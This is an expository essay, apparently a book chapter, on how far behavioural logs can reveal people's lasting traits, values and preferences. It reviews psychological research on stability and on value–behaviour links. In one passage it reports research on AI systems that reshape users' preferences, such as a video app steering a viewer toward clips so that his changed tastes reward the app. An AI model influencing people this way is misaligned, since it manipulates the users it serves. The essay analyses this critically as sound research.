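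Smaller studies of adults give some further support. Beckmann, Birney and colleagues (2021), in *Personality dynamics at work*, followed 346 professionals in Australian organisations, both at work and in laboratory-like sessions. Their reactions to situations, measured for neuroticism and conscientiousness, were relatively stable over time and between the two settings. However, differences in how much people varied predicted little else. Neubauer and Schmiedek (2020), in *Studying within-person variation and within-person couplings in intensive longitudinal data*, describe research in which people whose mood suffered most from daily stress had more emotional distress, and more often had mood or anxiety disorders, ten years later. This doesn't prove that the reactions themselves lasted ten years.

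### Large interactions that traits don't explain

People encounter different situations in daily life, which makes their reactions hard to compare. *Distinguishing Four Types of Person × Situation Interactions* (Kuper, von Garrel and colleagues, 2024) avoided this problem by showing everyone standardised scenes. One study used 62 pictures with 622 people, and the other used 62 first-person videos with 818 people. The paper separates four ways in which person and situation can combine. The examples in the table are invented.

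| What the researchers measured | Example | Size |
|---|---|---|
| All differences in how people respond to particular scenes | One person feels lively at a wedding and tense in a meeting, and another the reverse | Large |
| Differences in how people respond to one named feature | Conflict makes some people quieter than others | Sizeable |
| Differences between scenes in how much a named trait matters | Extraverts differ from introverts more at a party than in a library | Smaller but consistent |
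| A named trait changing the response to a named feature | Conflict quietens introverts more than extraverts | Very small |

In *Cultural Differences in the Personality Triad*, Kuper, Gardiner and colleagues tested the relationship in the last row with 15,221 people, mostly students, in 61 countries and one further region. These interactions were again small. Each participant described only one situation from the previous day, so the data can't show anyone's signature. However, they make it less likely that the weak result was specific to Western samples.

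People differ a lot in how they react, but their scores on the standard traits explain little of the difference. An analyst who knew that Maya is conscientious and that guests are coming would still not know how she will shop. The analyst would need logs of how she has shopped for guests before. Goals, beliefs or values might explain people's reactions better than traits do, as the 1995 theory suggests, but these two projects measured traits and so didn't test this.

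The evidence on adults also relies heavily on self-reports, so a bad mood could affect both ratings. Neubauer and Schmiedek point out that people who feel bad may also behave in ways that bring stressful events on themselves. In *Individual Differences in Situational Contingencies as Personality Variables*, a project that began in 2024, Kuper set out to compare three measures of the same people's reactions. About 525 people were to report on their social encounters for 18 days, say how they would behave in 40 filmed situations, and then be filmed interacting with trained role-players in 20 laboratory situations. If the measures disagree, much of the existing evidence may be about how people see their reactions, and a log of their actions might not show the same patterns.

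### How many observations would it take?

In general, the reliability of an estimated reaction is

reliability = T / (T + E / (n · v)).

*T* is the variance of people's true reactions, and a larger *T* makes those reactions easier to tell apart. *E* is the variance in behaviour that the situation leaves unexplained, *n* is the number of observations per person, and *v* is how much the situation varies for that person.

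The 2022 studies collected 32,052 reports from 952 people, or about 34 per person, and had a reliability of 0.47. Researchers often aim for 0.80. If *T*, *E* and *v* stay the same, the number of reports needed is proportional to reliability / (1 − reliability). This ratio is 0.89 at a reliability of 0.47 and 4 at 0.80, so reaching 0.80 takes about 4.5 times as many reports, or roughly 150 per person. (The Spearman-Brown formula gives the same answer.) If reactions and errors follow bell curves and we compare any two people, the one with the stronger estimated reaction would really have the stronger reaction 85% of the time at a reliability of 0.80, compared with 74% at 0.47.

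This is a rough estimate. Both starting figures are averages over five studies and many different reactions, and some reactions will need far more data than others. It also assumes that the extra reports are as informative as the original ones. Reports made an hour apart would be less informative, because a passing mood could affect both. A logged click or purchase may also be less informative than a person's rating of their own state, which would raise the estimate.

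Neubauer and Voss, in *Inter-Individual Differences in Within-Person Process Parameters as Predictors of Future Behavior*, reached a similar order of magnitude by simulation. They recommend about 100 measurements per person, the largest number they tried, and a model that explains about 20% of the variation within each person. Adding more participants hardly improved the estimate for any one person, so a company with millions of users may still need a long record of each one. When there is little data on someone, this kind of model also pulls their estimate towards the average person's reaction, so individual signatures tend to disappear from the estimates.

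Collecting all 150 reports in a single period also limits how well they can predict a person's later reactions, because better measurement can't make the reaction itself more stable. Under the same assumptions, and with a latent stability of 0.43, an estimate from 34 reports should correlate at about 0.29 with the person's true reaction in a later period, and an estimate from 150 reports at only 0.38. Five batches of 30 reports from separate periods would do better, at about 0.48, if people's reactions fluctuate around a lasting level instead of drifting away from it.

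### What would a log have to contain?

A log can show a signature only if it records which situation the person was in. The place, the company and the activity only partly define the situation, because people interpret the same circumstances differently. Bauditz and colleagues cite a study in which participants' own ratings of their situations predicted their states better than their companions' ratings of the same situations did. Labels that an analyst adds afterwards may be less accurate still, because the analyst, unlike the companions, was not present.

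The choice of labels also affects how widely a signature applies to new situations. "Shops cheaply on this website" applies only to that website, while "spends more when other people will see what she bought" could, if true, also apply to restaurants, clothes and presents. The camp researchers chose features such as teasing and praise for this reason, but they compared profiles using new encounters at the same camp and did not test predictions in a new place.

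The situations in the log must also vary. If Maya had no pay rise during the year, *v* is zero for pay rises, no matter how many orders the log contains.

Rare situations need longer records. Suppose Maya has guests once a month, and the shop knows in which weeks. For a situation that is either present or absent, *v* equals *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of weeks in which it occurs. So *v* is 0.25 for something that happens every other week and 0.18 for monthly guests. If 150 orders would be enough for the situation that happens every other week, the shop needs about 210 to measure how Maya reacts to guests. At one order a week, that takes four years, and by then she may treat her guests differently.

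## How long do traits, values and preferences stay the same?

If a shop needs four years of orders to learn how Maya treats her guests, it has to assume that she treats them much the same way throughout. Psychologists have tested similar assumptions about traits and values by giving people the same questionnaire again after years or decades. Adults' answers are generally fairly stable. Particular choices are less stable, and some people change theirs within days.

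### Rank, level and order

A person can stay the same in one respect while changing in another. In the invented figures below, three shoppers rate from 0 to 10 how important thrift and hospitality are to them, at age 25 and again at 45.

| | Thrift at 25 | Thrift at 45 | Hospitality at 25 | Hospitality at 45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maya | 7 | 9 | 8 | 8 |
| Omar | 5 | 7 | 4 | 4 |
| Lena | 3 | 5 | 6 | 6 |

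The shoppers keep their places relative to one another, so the correlation between their scores at the two ages, which psychologists call rank-order stability, is a perfect 1.0 for both values. But everyone's thrift has gone up by two points, and the correlation doesn't reflect this. Maya's own priorities have also changed order, because she used to put hospitality above thrift and now puts thrift first.

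A bank looking for its thriftiest customers would only need to know how they rank against each other on thrift. To predict whether Maya will buy good wine for her guests or save the money, we would need to know how she ranks her own values, such as hospitality and thrift. Unfortunately, most research is about how people rank against each other.

### Traits over years and decades

*The rank-order consistency of personality traits from childhood to old age* (Roberts and DelVecchio, 2000) pooled 3,217 correlations from 152 studies that had measured the same people at least twice, and adjusted the results to a common interval of 6.7 years. The last column below converts the paper's figures into a probability, assuming scores follow a bell curve.

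| Age | Correlation over 6.7 years | Chance that the higher scorer of two people still scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| Childhood | 0.31 | 60% |
| College years | 0.54 | 68% |
| 30 | 0.64 | 72% |
| 50 to 70 | 0.74 | 77% |

Researchers still disagree about how the rank-order stability of personality traits changes after the mid-twenties. *Personality Stability and Change* (Bleidorn and colleagues, 2022) synthesised newer studies with 178,503 participants and found that stability rises until young adulthood, with little sign of a further increase after 25. *The Development of the Rank-Order Stability of the Big Five* (Seifert, Rohrer and colleagues, 2022) analysed two large national panels and supports an older view that stability rises until midlife and falls in old age. On either view, a profile of a teenager is likely to go out of date sooner than one of a 40-year-old. Bleidorn and colleagues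 also found that narrow traits were less stable than broad ones. This matters here because the traits we can read off a log, such as how promptly someone answers messages, are usually narrow.

Stability also falls as the interval grows. *Sixteen Going on Sixty-Six* (Damian, Spengler and colleagues, 2019) compared 1,795 Americans' descriptions of themselves in high school with their descriptions 50 years later. The correlation for individual traits averaged only 0.23. Each person's profile across all the traits correlated at 0.37 with their earlier profile, partly because most people's profiles are somewhat alike. After the researchers removed this shared pattern, the correlation was 0.17.

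### Separating change from measurement error

A low correlation between two questionnaires can mean that people changed, that the questionnaire measured them badly, or both. If the questionnaire has reliability *R* on each occasion, and people's true scores correlate at *s*, the observed correlation is

r = R · s.

Dividing by *R* therefore gives an estimate of how stable the people themselves were. This kind of correction raises Damian and colleagues' estimate from 0.23 to 0.31.

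With three measurements, it is possible to estimate *R* from the correlations alone, because real change builds up over time while measurement error affects each questionnaire only once. *Do students' personality traits change during medical training?* provides suitable figures. The students' traits had an average correlation of 0.675 between years 1 and 3, 0.692 between years 3 and 6, and 0.564 between years 1 and 6. If changes in the two periods are independent, multiplying the two shorter correlations counts *R* twice, while the longest correlation counts it once. Dividing the product by the longest correlation gives

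R ≈ (0.675 × 0.692) / 0.564 ≈ 0.83.

The corrected stability is then about 0.82 over the first period, 0.84 over the second and 0.68 over all five years. Roughly a third to a half of the apparent instability in the two shorter periods was measurement error. (The assumption of independent changes may be wrong, since people who change under pressure sometimes change back.)

Corrections of this kind make adult personality look very stable. Ferguson (2010), in *A Meta-Analysis of Normal and Disordered Personality Across the Life Span*, found that measurement error significantly lowered the correlations in such studies, so some of them may have mistaken it for change. The psychologist James Conley had earlier estimated the corrected stability of traits at 0.98 a year, according to Replication Index's *The Hierarchy of Consistency Revisited* (2019). If that rate compounds, it implies a correlation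 of 0.87 after 6.7 years, 0.82 after ten and 0.36 after fifty. Roberts and DelVecchio's 0.74 for people over 50 would match the 0.87 if their questionnaires had a reliability of 0.85. The 0.36 is close to Damian and colleagues' corrected 0.31, although most of the studies behind Conley's estimate covered ten years or less.

But stability need not keep falling. *Stability and Change of Personality Traits, Self-Esteem, and Well-Being* (Anusic and Schimmack, 2016) fitted a model in which part of each trait never changes and the rest drifts, and attributed 83% of the reliable variance to the unchanging part. Taken literally, this means that corrected correlations would never fall below 0.83, which is hard to reconcile with the correlation of 0.31 over fifty years. The fifty-year study started with teenagers, which probably explains some of the difference. I would also read "unchanging" to mean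 unchanging over the length of a typical study.

The corrected figure measures how much people changed, but the uncorrected figure is the relevant one for anyone who has to act on an old profile, because the profile still contains its original errors.

People's trait levels also change, and by more than most of us expect. *Personality traits are less stable than people think* (Wright, Krämer and colleagues, 2026) combined data from eight panels in four countries, with 166,971 participants. Between the ages of 15 and 90, average extraversion fell by 0.78 standard deviations and life satisfaction by 0.51, while conscientiousness rose by 0.48 and self-esteem by 0.22. Yet 887 Americans surveyed for the paper expected personality traits to change less over a lifetime than nearly everything else they were asked about. Of the 32 measures in the panels, the importance of religion was the closest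 to a value, and it had the smallest total change, counting both rises and falls.

### Values over years

Most long-term research on values uses questionnaires based on Schwartz's theory, which sorts ten basic values into four groups. Conservation covers security, conformity and tradition, and openness to change covers independence, excitement and pleasure. Self-transcendence is concern for other people and nature, and self-enhancement is the pursuit of achievement and power.

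*Stability and change of basic personal values in early adulthood* (Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues, 2016) surveyed 270 people aged 20 to 28 three times, four years apart. The average rank-order stability of the ten values was 0.69 over the first interval and 0.77 over the second. *Values Stability and Change in Adulthood* (Milfont, Milojev and Sibley, 2016) followed 3,962 New Zealanders aged 25 to 75 for three years. It describes their value priorities as highly stable, except for conservation values among women, where stability peaked at age 50 and then declined. *Intra-Individual Value Change in Adulthood* (Schuster and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 25 samples of adults and found moderate to high rank-order stability, even when people went through major life changes.

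Smallenbroek and Stanciu (2024), in *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults*, cite an average correlation of 0.75 over six weeks. Few people's values can have changed much in that time, so most of the shortfall from 1.0 is probably measurement error. Vecchione and colleagues' figures over four years are about as high, which suggests that their respondents' ranks hardly changed. The comparison is rough, though. Correcting for measurement error by dividing 0.77 by 0.75 would give a stability above 1.0, which is impossible, so the questionnaire must have been more reliable in one sample than in the other. Smallenbroek and Stanciu also cite an average of 0.56 over one to two years, from studies of people who were becoming parents or going through other transitions. Such people's values may be less stable than most, even if Schuster and colleagues are right that transitions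 rarely overturn them.

Vecchione and colleagues also compared how each person ranked their values over time. For three-quarters of the respondents, the ranking correlated at more than 0.45 with their ranking four years earlier, and at more than 0.61 over the second interval. The remaining quarter had lower correlations, so their priorities may have changed considerably. These correlations probably overstate everyone's stability slightly, because most people rate kindness to those close to them above power, so even two strangers' rankings will tend to agree. Damian and colleagues' correlation for traits fell by more than half when they removed this kind of shared pattern.

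Average levels of values change slowly, and not always in the same direction. Smallenbroek and Stanciu analysed the answers of 10,860 Dutch adults between 2008 and 2019 and found that values kept changing into late adulthood, though faster in younger people. In earlier research that they summarise, Germans came to place more importance on conservation values over about two decades, while New Zealanders came to place less on them over three years. Ageing alone can't explain both results. People in a panel age while living through the same recessions and elections, so researchers find it hard to separate the effects of ageing from the effects of those events.

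### What questionnaires can't tell us about logs

Nearly all of this evidence comes from questionnaires in which people describe themselves, so it doesn't show that logged behaviour is equally stable. When Maya rates how important security is to her in general, she averages across situations herself. She may also answer from a settled view of herself, regardless of what she has done lately. If she changes jobs or moves house, her purchases could change within a week while her questionnaire answers stay the same. Her values could also change while a tight budget keeps her purchases the same.

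In *Rank-Order Consistency and Profile Stability of Self- and Informant-Reports of Personal Values*, Dobewall and Aavik (2016) asked both participants and people who knew them to rate the participants' values. Over three years, the ratings by others were no less stable than the participants' own. This makes it less likely that values appear stable only because people keep describing themselves the same way. But friends and relatives can also form an opinion of someone and stick to it, and the study still compared only questionnaire answers.

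The studies do support the more modest conclusion that most adults have value priorities that last for years, at least as they and their acquaintances describe them. An analyst therefore has something fairly durable to look for.

### Choices between kidney patients

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) studied people's choices over several days. They asked members of the public which of two imaginary patients should get the only available kidney. Eight features described each patient, including the years of life a transplant would add, the number of dependent children, past drinking and past violent crimes. The analysis covers 404 people who gave valid answers in at least three sessions, usually about two days apart. Each session had 60 comparisons. Six of them came up twice in every session, and the researchers shuffled the order of the features and the patients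 so that people wouldn't recognise the repeats.

On average, people went against their own usual answer to a repeated case between 6 and 20% of the time. They did so more often in hard cases, where several features favoured each patient, than in cases where one feature favoured one patient and seven favoured the other. Someone who tossed a coin every time would also give one answer more often by chance, and would go against it only 34 to 38% of the time over six to ten showings. The average rate of 20% on the hardest cases was therefore more than half the rate expected from tossing a coin.

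A changed answer doesn't have to mean a changed decision rule. A person who sees almost nothing to choose between two patients may pick either, while weighing the features exactly as before. To look for changes in the rule, Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session. A model of this kind has the form

ln [P(A) / P(B)] = β₁(A₁ − B₁) + … + β₈(A₈ − B₈),

where *A₁* and *B₁* are the two patients' values on the first feature and *β₁* is the weight that the person gives it. They then had the models from two sessions predict the person's choices in 10,000 random comparisons, and calculated how far the predictions agreed beyond chance:

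agreement = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance).

If two models agreed on 85% of predictions and would agree on 50% by chance, the score would be 0.70. Scores were slightly lower for sessions further apart in time (correlation −0.12).

The researchers then divided people at the median on both measures.

| | Rule more stable | Rule less stable |
|---|---|---|
| Answers more stable | 147 people | 49 people |
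| Answers less stable | 55 people | 153 people |

The two kinds of instability usually went together, but because the dividing lines are medians, these numbers don't show how many people were unstable in absolute terms. The link could partly be an artefact, since 60 answers are few for estimating eight weights. If someone answers erratically, two models of their choices will differ even if their underlying rule never changed. Keswani and colleagues also report that people in the bottom-right group shifted their weights more and more over the sessions, but their measure is a running total of changes, so it can only rise.

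The predictive models' errors are better evidence of real change. Models trained on one person's answers made errors 16 percentage points more often for the group that was unstable in both respects than for the group that was stable in both. Random answering could explain that gap, but it could not easily explain why, in the unstable group, models trained on one session got worse the further ahead they had to predict, because random answers are equally hard to predict at any distance. The decline was statistically significant for three of the four training sessions and narrowly missed significance for the fourth. So within about a week, at least some of these people seem to have changed how they made decisions.

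The choices alone couldn't explain why some people's answers stayed stable while others' changed. People with stable answers tended to rely on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have been tired and taken a shortcut, or practice may have helped them work out what they thought was important. People who kept using many features and changing their answers may not have formed a view yet, or they may have thought carefully about each case afresh. An analyst would want to ignore the effects of fatigue but respect a considered change of mind, and both can produce the same sequence of choices. Keswani and colleagues conclude that we need to know people's reasoning as well as their choices.

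The participants were laypeople allocating kidneys to imaginary patients, so their choices had no real consequences. Surgeons' choices might be more stable over time. Shoppers have much more practice at their decisions than these participants had, but often less reason to think hard about them.

### Do people have preferences before anyone asks?

One explanation for such instability is that people often form a preference only when they need one. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found influential evidence for this in 1971. They offered people pairs of bets with nearly the same average payoff. In one pair, the safe bet had a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The long shot had a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Many people chose the safe bet but set a higher selling price for the long shot. In the first experiment, 127 of 173 participants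 did this every time they had chosen the safe bet. Lichtenstein and Slovic later found the same pattern among gamblers playing for their own money in a Las Vegas casino.

The usual explanation is that naming a price draws attention to the dollar amounts, while choosing draws it to the odds. If so, neither answer is the person's real preference with some noise added. Each service's logs record only one kind of answer, so the same person could look cautious in the records of a shop, where customers choose between products at fixed prices, and bold in those of an auction site, where they name their own.

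The psychologist Nick Chater goes much further in *The Mind Is Flat* (2018), arguing that people have no hidden store of beliefs, motives and preferences. He thinks the brain improvises each answer, and that people are fairly consistent because they improvise from memories of what they did before. He draws on experiments in which people chose the more attractive of two photographed faces and the experimenter then secretly handed them the other photograph. Most didn't notice, and many explained their "choice" by pointing to features of the face they had turned down. If Chater is right, a log might still predict Maya's next purchase, because she improvises from her past purchases, but she would have no underlying values to recover from it.

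Zhi-Xuan and colleagues take a less radical view, in which people build particular preferences from their reasons and lasting values. This view fits the finding that people change their answers more often in hard cases. If a person's values stay the same and one option is better for them by 3 units of utility, the choice formula used in preference learning, with β = 1, implies that they choose it 95% of the time and give different answers on two occasions only 9% of the time. If the difference is 0.2, they choose the better option 55% of the time and give different answers on almost half of all pairs of occasions.

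Random wavering can't explain Lichtenstein and Slovic's results, though, because most of their participants' inconsistencies ran in the same direction. A defender of stable values has to add that the form of the question changes how much weight each value gets. That is plausible, but then even a perfect list of Maya's values would not be enough to predict what she will choose.

Stable answers to value questionnaires don't refute Chater either. Someone who has often said that honesty matters to them can repeat it without consulting anything deeper. In 1998, Gregory Maio and James Olson found that asking people to analyse their reasons for holding a value changed how important they rated it. The effect disappeared when the researchers first gave people reasons for the value. This suggests that some values are less settled than steady questionnaire answers imply, and could change the first time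 someone seriously reflects on them.

### Which version of the person should count?

If Maya's preferences change, someone acting on her behalf could follow her latest preferences, her earlier ones or some average. The latest seem the obvious choice if she has reconsidered, but a poor one if she is exhausted. Her later approval doesn't always show which choice was right, because whatever changed her preferences may also have changed what she approves of.

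Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) examine this problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. Standard models of decision-making assign each outcome a fixed reward, but in their model the reward depends on the person's preferences at the time, which an AI system's earlier actions can influence. Suppose Omar gets 6 points of enjoyment from a month of documentaries and 4 from a month of short clips. If a video app shows him only clips for a month, his tastes change, and he then gets 9 from a month of clips. The table shows his total enjoyment over a year, measured by his original tastes and by his changed tastes.

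| Tastes used as the measure | App shows documentaries | App shows clips |
|---|---|---|
| Omar's at the start | 72 | 48 |
| Omar's in each month | 72 | 103 |
| Omar's at the end | 72 | 108 |

The app should stick to documentaries if Omar's original tastes are the measure. It should change his tastes under either of the other two measures, and when his final tastes are the measure, the app in effect chooses the standard by which it is judged. Carroll and colleagues show that methods which assume fixed preferences can reward a system for this kind of influence, even when the person wouldn't want it. But always deferring to the original tastes would also count against helping Omar acquire a taste he would be glad to have. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of defining the system's goal, and find that each either leaves room for unwanted influence or is so cautious that it rules out help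 people would welcome.

Their argument also affects how we should read old logs. If an app's recommendations have already shaped what Omar watches, his viewing history reflects the app's influence along with his tastes.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences are the wrong target for AI systems in any case. Using them as the target assumes that they are fixed, complete and independent of context. Completeness means that for any two options, a person prefers one or is indifferent between them. But a person might have no common scale for years of life and dependent children, and so be unable to compare two kidney patients. An extra year of life for one patient should settle the choice if the person is indifferent, but it may make no difference if they can't compare the two. A forced choice hides this distinction because the person has to pick someone, and the model then turns the pick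 into a weight.

They propose that an AI system should instead follow standards suited to its role, such as those of a good assistant, and that the people it affects should negotiate and agree on those standards. They think learning from preferences can still work for a narrow task in which people are willing to trade their values off on a single scale. Their proposal would make an assistant less dependent on Maya's passing inclinations, because a good assistant doesn't exploit a weak moment even if it can predict one from her log. But the assistant would still need to know what she values. When shopping for her, it would have to choose between the cheap wine and the good one, and it couldn't learn from a general standard for assistants how much she cares about her guests.

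## How much do people's values show in what they do?

An assistant could learn from Maya's past purchases how much she cares about her guests only if her values affect what she buys strongly enough to be distinguished from other influences. Psychologists have studied this mostly by giving people one questionnaire about their values and another about what they do. People who rate a value highly tend to report more of the behaviour that fits it, but the connection to any single act is usually weak.

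### Ten values in a circle

Researchers often measure values by asking about attitudes to particular subjects, such as religion, politics or work. The European Social Survey (2023) set out to measure the broader motivations behind such attitudes, and based its questions on Schwartz's ten values.

| Value | What the person wants | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | To think and act independently | Openness to change |
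| Stimulation | Excitement and novelty | Openness to change |
| Hedonism | Pleasure | Openness to change, partly self-enhancement |
| Achievement | Success by other people's standards | Self-enhancement |
| Power | Control over people and resources | Self-enhancement |
| Security | Safety, for themselves and for society | Conservation |
| Conformity | To keep to the rules and not upset others | Conservation |
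| Tradition | To keep up religious, family or cultural customs | Conservation |
| Benevolence | The welfare of the people close to them | Self-transcendence |
| Universalism | Tolerance, and protection for all people and for nature | Self-transcendence |

The values form a circle in roughly this order, with universalism next to self-direction. Neighbouring values are compatible, so one act can serve both. Values on opposite sides conflict. For example, a night of heavy drinking may bring pleasure and excitement, but it doesn't serve conformity. Someone can hold two opposing values, but according to the theory they have to act on them at different times.

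The circle also predicts how an act should correlate with all ten values. If the act expresses one value most directly, its correlation with any other value should be about

r(θ) = A · cos θ,

where *A* is the correlation with the first value and θ is the angle between the two values on the circle. Suppose the ten values are evenly spaced, which is a simplification. An act that correlates at 0.30 with tradition would then correlate at 0.24 with each of tradition's neighbours and at −0.30 with the value directly opposite. Schwartz and Butenko (2014), in a Russian study also called *Values and behavior*, found curves close to this shape for almost all of the 19 narrower values in a later version of the theory. For 18 of the 19, the behaviour that they had picked in advance to express the value was also the one that correlated with it most.

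An analyst may therefore be able to tell which side of the circle someone's behaviour points to, but will find it much harder to tell neighbouring values apart, because correlations of 0.30 and 0.24 are so close.

### Why people do the same things for different reasons

For *Behavioral Signatures of Values in Everyday Behavior in Retrospective and Real-Time Self-Reports* (2019), Skimina, Cieciuch and colleagues asked 374 people in Poland, seven times a day for a week, what they had been doing in the past 15 minutes. Each time, the participants also rated how important nine values had been to them during the activity. The researchers kept the acts that people had connected most strongly with a value and sorted them into categories. The percentages below are shares of all strong connections for each activity.

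| Activity | Most common aim | Another common aim |
|---|---|---|
| Watching television | Enjoying themselves, 49% | Something new or exciting, 16% |
| Preparing for school | Being better than others, 43% | Helping someone they did not know, 14% |
| Cooking | Helping people they care about, 27% | Gaining some advantage, 18% |
| Exercise | Being better than others, 20% | Gaining some advantage, 18% |
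| Shopping | Helping people they care about, 19% | Gaining some advantage, 19% |

Two or more values were often important for 14 of the 17 most common activities. An analyst who knew only the activity and always guessed the value most often linked to it would match about a third of the strong connections across all 17. These figures already exclude acts with no strong connection to any value.

Part of the spread comes from the wording of the questions. "Gain some advantage for yourself" was meant to measure power, but participants also applied it to eating and sleeping. Some of the connections with helping strangers look just as odd. Better questions would probably reduce the spread, but people would still exercise for different reasons.

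People can even do the same thing for opposing reasons. Suppose half the members of a choir sing to outshine the others and half sing to please their friends. Every singer came because of something they valued, but attendance might correlate with neither achievement nor benevolence, because the two halves cancel out. A correlation near zero therefore doesn't prove that values had no influence.

The same value can also lead to opposite acts. A father who puts his family first may work late to support them, or refuse overtime to be home for dinner. His choice depends on what he thinks they need and how much money they have. In a separate questionnaire study, Skimina and colleagues found that people who cared more about nature composted more (a correlation of 0.21), but also went fishing or hunting more (0.14). An analyst who counted fishing or hunting as evidence against caring about nature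 would have got the direction of the relationship wrong, at least in this sample.

### How strong is the connection?

*Values and Behavior* (Bardi and Schwartz, 2003) examined behaviours that express each of the ten values. Stimulation and tradition were strongly related to the matching behaviours, hedonism, power, universalism and self-direction moderately, and security, conformity, achievement and benevolence only marginally. So even if a log contained the right kinds of behaviour, we might be able to infer quite well how much someone values excitement but learn little about how much they care for their friends.

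The questionnaire study by Skimina and colleagues resembles a log more closely than studies of acts that psychologists chose because they express values. They asked 703 people how often in the past year they had done each of 209 everyday things, from ironing to going to a casino, and compared the answers with 19 values, allowing for age and gender. Most of the correlations were very weak. The highest, at 0.37, was between tradition and following religious programmes on radio or television.

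Combining acts strengthened the correlations, as Epstein would have expected. For each value, the researchers added up the ten acts that correlated with it most, and these totals correlated with the values at 0.25 to 0.45, averaging 0.32. If scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.32 means that, of two people picked at random, the one with the higher total has a 60% chance of holding the value more strongly.

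Even these figures are probably too high, because the researchers chose the ten acts and tested them on the same people. If none of the 209 acts were related to a value or to each other, the ten with the largest correlations among 703 people would still average about 0.09 by chance, and their total would correlate with the value at about 0.28. Real acts are correlated with each other (people who go to parties also get hangovers, for example), which reduces the effect of chance. If the chosen acts correlated with each other at 0.2, chance would produce about 0.17. The link between tradition and religious practice is much too strong to be chance, but the weakest correlations could shrink a lot in a new sample.

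Nine of the 19 values did not show noticeably in the 209 acts. The list included hardly anything that people do at work, and no quarrels or cooperation, so values such as tolerance and achievement had little chance to show. A supermarket's records also leave out work, quarrels and cooperation.

The two studies can't show whether people's memories make the connection look stronger than it is. They involved different people, and participants in the real-time study were asked what mattered during an activity, while those in the other study were asked what matters in general.

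An average correlation may also hide differences between people. In *Are value–behavior relations stronger than previously thought?*, Lee, Bardi and colleagues propose that a value is more closely related to behaviour among people who consider it more important. This seems plausible, since two people who care little about tradition may follow traditions equally rarely, even if one cares slightly less than the other. If the proposal is right, a log would be more informative about a person's highest values than about the order of the rest.

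Researchers have also begun to study whole patterns of values. *Applying Personal Values to Unveil Motivations Underlying Behaviors* pools earlier research on helpful and harmful behaviour and compares the full set of values associated with each. This approach suits the circular theory better than testing one value at a time, because an act that serves one value usually works against another.

### When one person supplies both answers

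In most of this research, the same person rates their values and reports their behaviour. Someone who likes to appear kind may exaggerate both. If a shared bias of this sort accounts for a fraction *m* of the variance in each set of answers, the observed correlation is

r_observed = (1 − m) · r + m,

where *r* is the correlation without the bias. A true correlation of 0.20 would appear as 0.28 if *m* were 10%, and as 0.36 if it were 20%. Skimina and colleagues didn't estimate *m*, but they took steps to reduce it. They left two weeks between the questionnaires and subtracted each person's average rating from their rating of every value, so that people who call everything important would not distort the results.

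Ordinary measurement error, by contrast, makes correlations look weaker. The value scales had an average reliability of about 0.74, measured by how well the questions in each scale agreed. Correcting for this by dividing by the square root of 0.74 would raise a correlation from 0.32 to 0.37. So we can't assume that the published correlations are too high, although bias and error don't necessarily cancel out.

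Asking a friend to report the behaviour removes only some of the bias, because friends often share values and may assume they are more alike than they are. Observing behaviour would be better, but researchers have rarely measured the same kind of real behaviour often enough to pool the results. Most of the systematic work uses economic games, in which players divide money or points. In *Relationships between personal human values and social value orientation* (Nezlek, 2024), 1,655 students did a similar task, and those who favoured sharing scored higher on benevolence, universalism and conformity. These choices are imaginary, though, so being generous costs the students nothing.

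A correlation also doesn't show that the value came first. The psychologist Daryl Bem argued that people often work out their attitudes by looking at their own behaviour, much as an observer would. If Maya came to think of herself as thrifty in this way, her log and questionnaire would agree, but only until her income rose and she began to see herself differently.

### What weakens the connection?

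Bardi and Schwartz suggested that social norms are one reason some values hardly show in behaviour. Nearly everyone helps a friend move house if asked, including people who would rather not, so helping reveals little about who values benevolence. Skydiving is a better sign of what someone values, because few people feel obliged to do it.

Psychologists call a situation strong if it pressures everyone to act the same way. Cautious and daring drivers both stop at a red light, but they may behave differently at a yellow one. On this view, an analyst can learn little about a person from logs of strong situations and should look for situations that leave people more room to act differently.

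The evidence is mixed on whether people's traits and values show more in their behaviour when the situation constrains them less. In 2009, Rustin Meyer, Reeshad Dalal and Silvia Bonaccio found that conscientiousness predicted job performance better in occupations that leave people more freedom. In the same year, William Cooper and Michael Withey complained that psychologists had accepted the claim without testing it properly. Ulrike Maaß and Matthias Ziegler looked for the effect in how narcissists promote themselves, and reported in 2017 that the strength of the situation made no difference. These studies were about personality traits, so the claim about values still rests largely on analogy.

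Participants in Skimina and colleagues' real-time study said that other people or circumstances had imposed 4,254 of their 13,873 activities (31%). The researchers left these out of the analysis because they assumed that imposed acts don't reflect a person's true values. If they are right, nearly a third of what people do may be of little use for inferring values, and most logs don't mark which activities were imposed. The researchers could have used their data to test this assumption, which is worth checking because people can also express their values in how they do something they have to do.

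Even when people are free to act, they often don't do what they intend. Ryan Rhodes and Gert-Jan de Bruijn reviewed studies of physical activity in 2013 and found that 46% of people who intended to exercise didn't follow through. Thomas Webb and Paschal Sheeran pooled 47 experiments in 2006 that had changed people's intentions, and found that the effect on behaviour was equivalent to a correlation of only 0.18. Intentions are more specific than values and closer to action, so behaviour probably reflects values even less reliably. Habit and cost are likely causes, but these figures don't show how much each contributes.

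In *How Do Values Affect Behavior?*, Sagiv and Roccas (2021) group the routes from values to behaviour under accessibility, interpretation and control. A value could fail to affect behaviour at any of these points. Maya may care about the environment but not think of it in the shop (accessibility), think of it but not realise that her choice of fish affects it (interpretation), or realise this and pick up her usual fish anyway because she is tired and in a hurry (control). Her receipt would be the same in all three cases, and also if she had thought it through and decided that feeding her guests well mattered more.

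### What Twitter users engage with and what they want to see

Social media companies use logs of users' behaviour to predict which posts each user will react to, and rank posts by those predictions. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) tested whether this kind of ranking gives people what they say they want. At the time, Twitter predicted ten kinds of engagement, such as replying to a tweet or lingering on it for at least two minutes. The company's own experiments had shown that people spent more time on the site with this ranking than with the newest tweets first.

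In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person, and the researchers also obtained the ten newest tweets from the accounts that person followed. Participants rated all of these tweets in random order, saying whether they wanted to see tweets like each one, how it made them feel and what emotions its author expressed. Comparing the two lists within each person controlled for some people choosing to follow angrier accounts than others.

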